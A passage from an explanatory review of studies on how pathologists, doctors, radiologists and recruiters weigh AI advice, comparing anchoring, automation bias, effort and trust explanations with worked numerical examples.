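e_H² / (e_H² + e_AI²),

where e_H and e_AI are the typical sizes of the person's error and the AI's. Two equally accurate estimates should therefore each get a weight of 0.5. Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the pathologists' own error without a time limit. When the limit raised their error to 15.3, the best weight for the AI would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56. The actual increase, from 0.41 to 0.48, is about the same size. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure strained people's thinking and made them anchor more, but sensible people would also lean more on the AI when they know they have had to rush.

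The measured weights may also be too high. A pathologist's second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's even if the pathologist ignored the AI, because both estimates depend on the same image.

The two measures do not identify separate causes either. Suppose an image contains 30% tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 10% and settles on 20%. Moving towards the AI's estimate counts as anchoring, and crossing the cut-off counts as automation bias. If the AI had estimated 24% and the pathologist had settled on 27%, they would have given its advice the same weight, but this would have counted only as anchoring.

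Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance was about 0.18 lower among those with more than 15 years of experience than among those with less than five, but only two pathologists were in the less experienced group. Reliance was also slightly lower when pathologists had been more confident in their own estimates, as the trust account predicts.

People abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's mistaken one 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. But Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory. A pathologist with a pile of slides can decide which ones deserve a longer look. The effort account is about that decision, and the countdown prevented people from making it.

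### Doctors and faulty advice from ChatGPT

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Each of the 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. They intended the errors to be recognisable to a trained doctor.

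| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

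However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. Suppose doctors would score 78% on the three altered cases without advice, 90% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice. Wrong advice would then lower their scores by 16 points, and the other 12 points of the 28-point gap would come from the benefit of right advice. The trial also can't show whether the course protected anyone, because every doctor had taken it.

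The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so they had some time to check. They may have thought checking was unnecessary, or checked and found ChatGPT's reasoning convincing. The trial does not show which.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes closer to testing the trust account. It gave 72 trained doctors six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers had produced with three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

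The trust account predicts this improvement, but so does the effort account, because the lights showed doctors where checking was most likely to be worth the effort. Some doctors may also have rejected an answer only because its light was red. They would have avoided ChatGPT's mistake by relying on other AI systems, without thinking harder about the patient. Doctors received the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

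### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's advice too little weight. This is evidence against the idea that professionals generally defer to machines.

In one study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from past patients in four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI did not have this history, which included laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

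By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate on average.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model similar to the anchoring formula of Rastogi and colleagues, but with w below 1, which means that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They call this automation neglect. They also found that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own view, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

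These mistakes can combine. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the evidence. A radiologist sees a shadow that favours disease by 4 to 1, but the patient's history favours no disease by 6 to 1. The AI's only evidence is the same shadow, so it reports odds of 4 to 1 for disease.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's estimate | Odds of disease | Chance of disease |
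|---|---|---|
| As the same evidence they already have | 4 to 6 | 40% |
| As new evidence, with too little weight (w = 0.5) | 4 × 2 to 6 | 57% |
| As new evidence, with normal weight (w = 1) | 4 × 4 to 6 | 73% |

The first row is correct because the AI has added nothing. A radiologist who makes both mistakes ends up in the second row and switches from "no disease" to "disease". If the patient is healthy, an experimenter would record that the radiologist abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. That looks like deference, although the radiologist gave the AI only half its normal weight.

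Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone can't make an AI's help harmful, but that counting the same evidence twice can. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce automation neglect but make the double counting more damaging. They calculate that most patients would currently be best served by either a radiologist or the AI working alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

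This is strong evidence against a general tendency to defer, at least among radiologists reading chest X-rays. It does not rule out every kind of bias, since counting the same evidence twice may itself be an error of reasoning. The double counting could also come from a wrong belief about what the AI had looked at, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

### Recruiters who worked less with a better AI

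Dell'Acqua (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 2022) directly tested whether professionals put in less effort when the AI is better. The experiment started from a model in which a recruiter can either follow an AI's advice or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. The recruiter makes the effort only if, after seeing the advice, they are less than 1 − C sure of the answer, where C is the cost of the effort as a share of what a right decision is worth. This is the acceptance rule for someone who is always right when they make the effort.

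Suppose C is 0.1. With an AI that leaves them 85% sure, recruiters make the effort and are always right. With a better AI that leaves them 95% sure, they follow it and are right 95% of the time. Their payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but their employer gets worse decisions.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. They had a financial incentive to judge the candidates' mathematical ability well. The CVs described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' choices with actual maths scores. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and they knew which type they had.

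Recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time on the CVs, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and judged candidates more accurately than those with a higher-quality AI. They also improved over time. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book by Ethan Mollick that describes the recruiters with the higher-quality AI as lazy and careless. On the effort account, those recruiters had noticed that checking was less likely to be worth the effort.

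Unusually, the experiment measured effort directly and told recruiters what kind of AI they had. Being wrong about the type of AI therefore can't explain why some of them worked less. They could still have misjudged how good a "high-performing" AI was, or how much their own effort could add.

Effort doesn't explain everything, though. The results came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who gained from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking for themselves, which helped them correct a poor AI but hurt them when the AI was perfect. Someone who follows a perfect AI makes no mistakes, so any mistake by recruiters using it was due to underreliance.

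Experts can also do worse with AI for reasons other than overreliance. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave randomly chosen customer service workers at Alibaba access to an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. The workers with the best customer ratings did worse, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. But these workers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. After using it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly, so it probably disrupted how they handled several customers at once. A manager who saw only the fall in quality could easily have mistaken it for overreliance.

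### What could explain the experts' mistakes?

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. The reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, they mostly said they trusted the AI more. Residents who said they had overlooked something seem to have looked at the image again, while those who said they trusted the AI more may not have. But people don't always know why they changed their minds.

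Changing the order in which doctors see the evidence is a better test for anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. As with the forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues, anchoring or effort could explain this difference, but general trust in the AI could not.

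Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest to isolating effort, and the work of Agarwal and colleagues is the most informative about how professionals weigh an AI's advice against their own evidence. The mammogram, pathology and ChatGPT experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained people, but they didn't vary the consequences of a mistake for the person making it. To test the effect of stakes on radiologists, researchers could randomly vary a bonus for each correct reading. They could also vary the number of scans per shift, which would limit the time for checking as a real caseload does.
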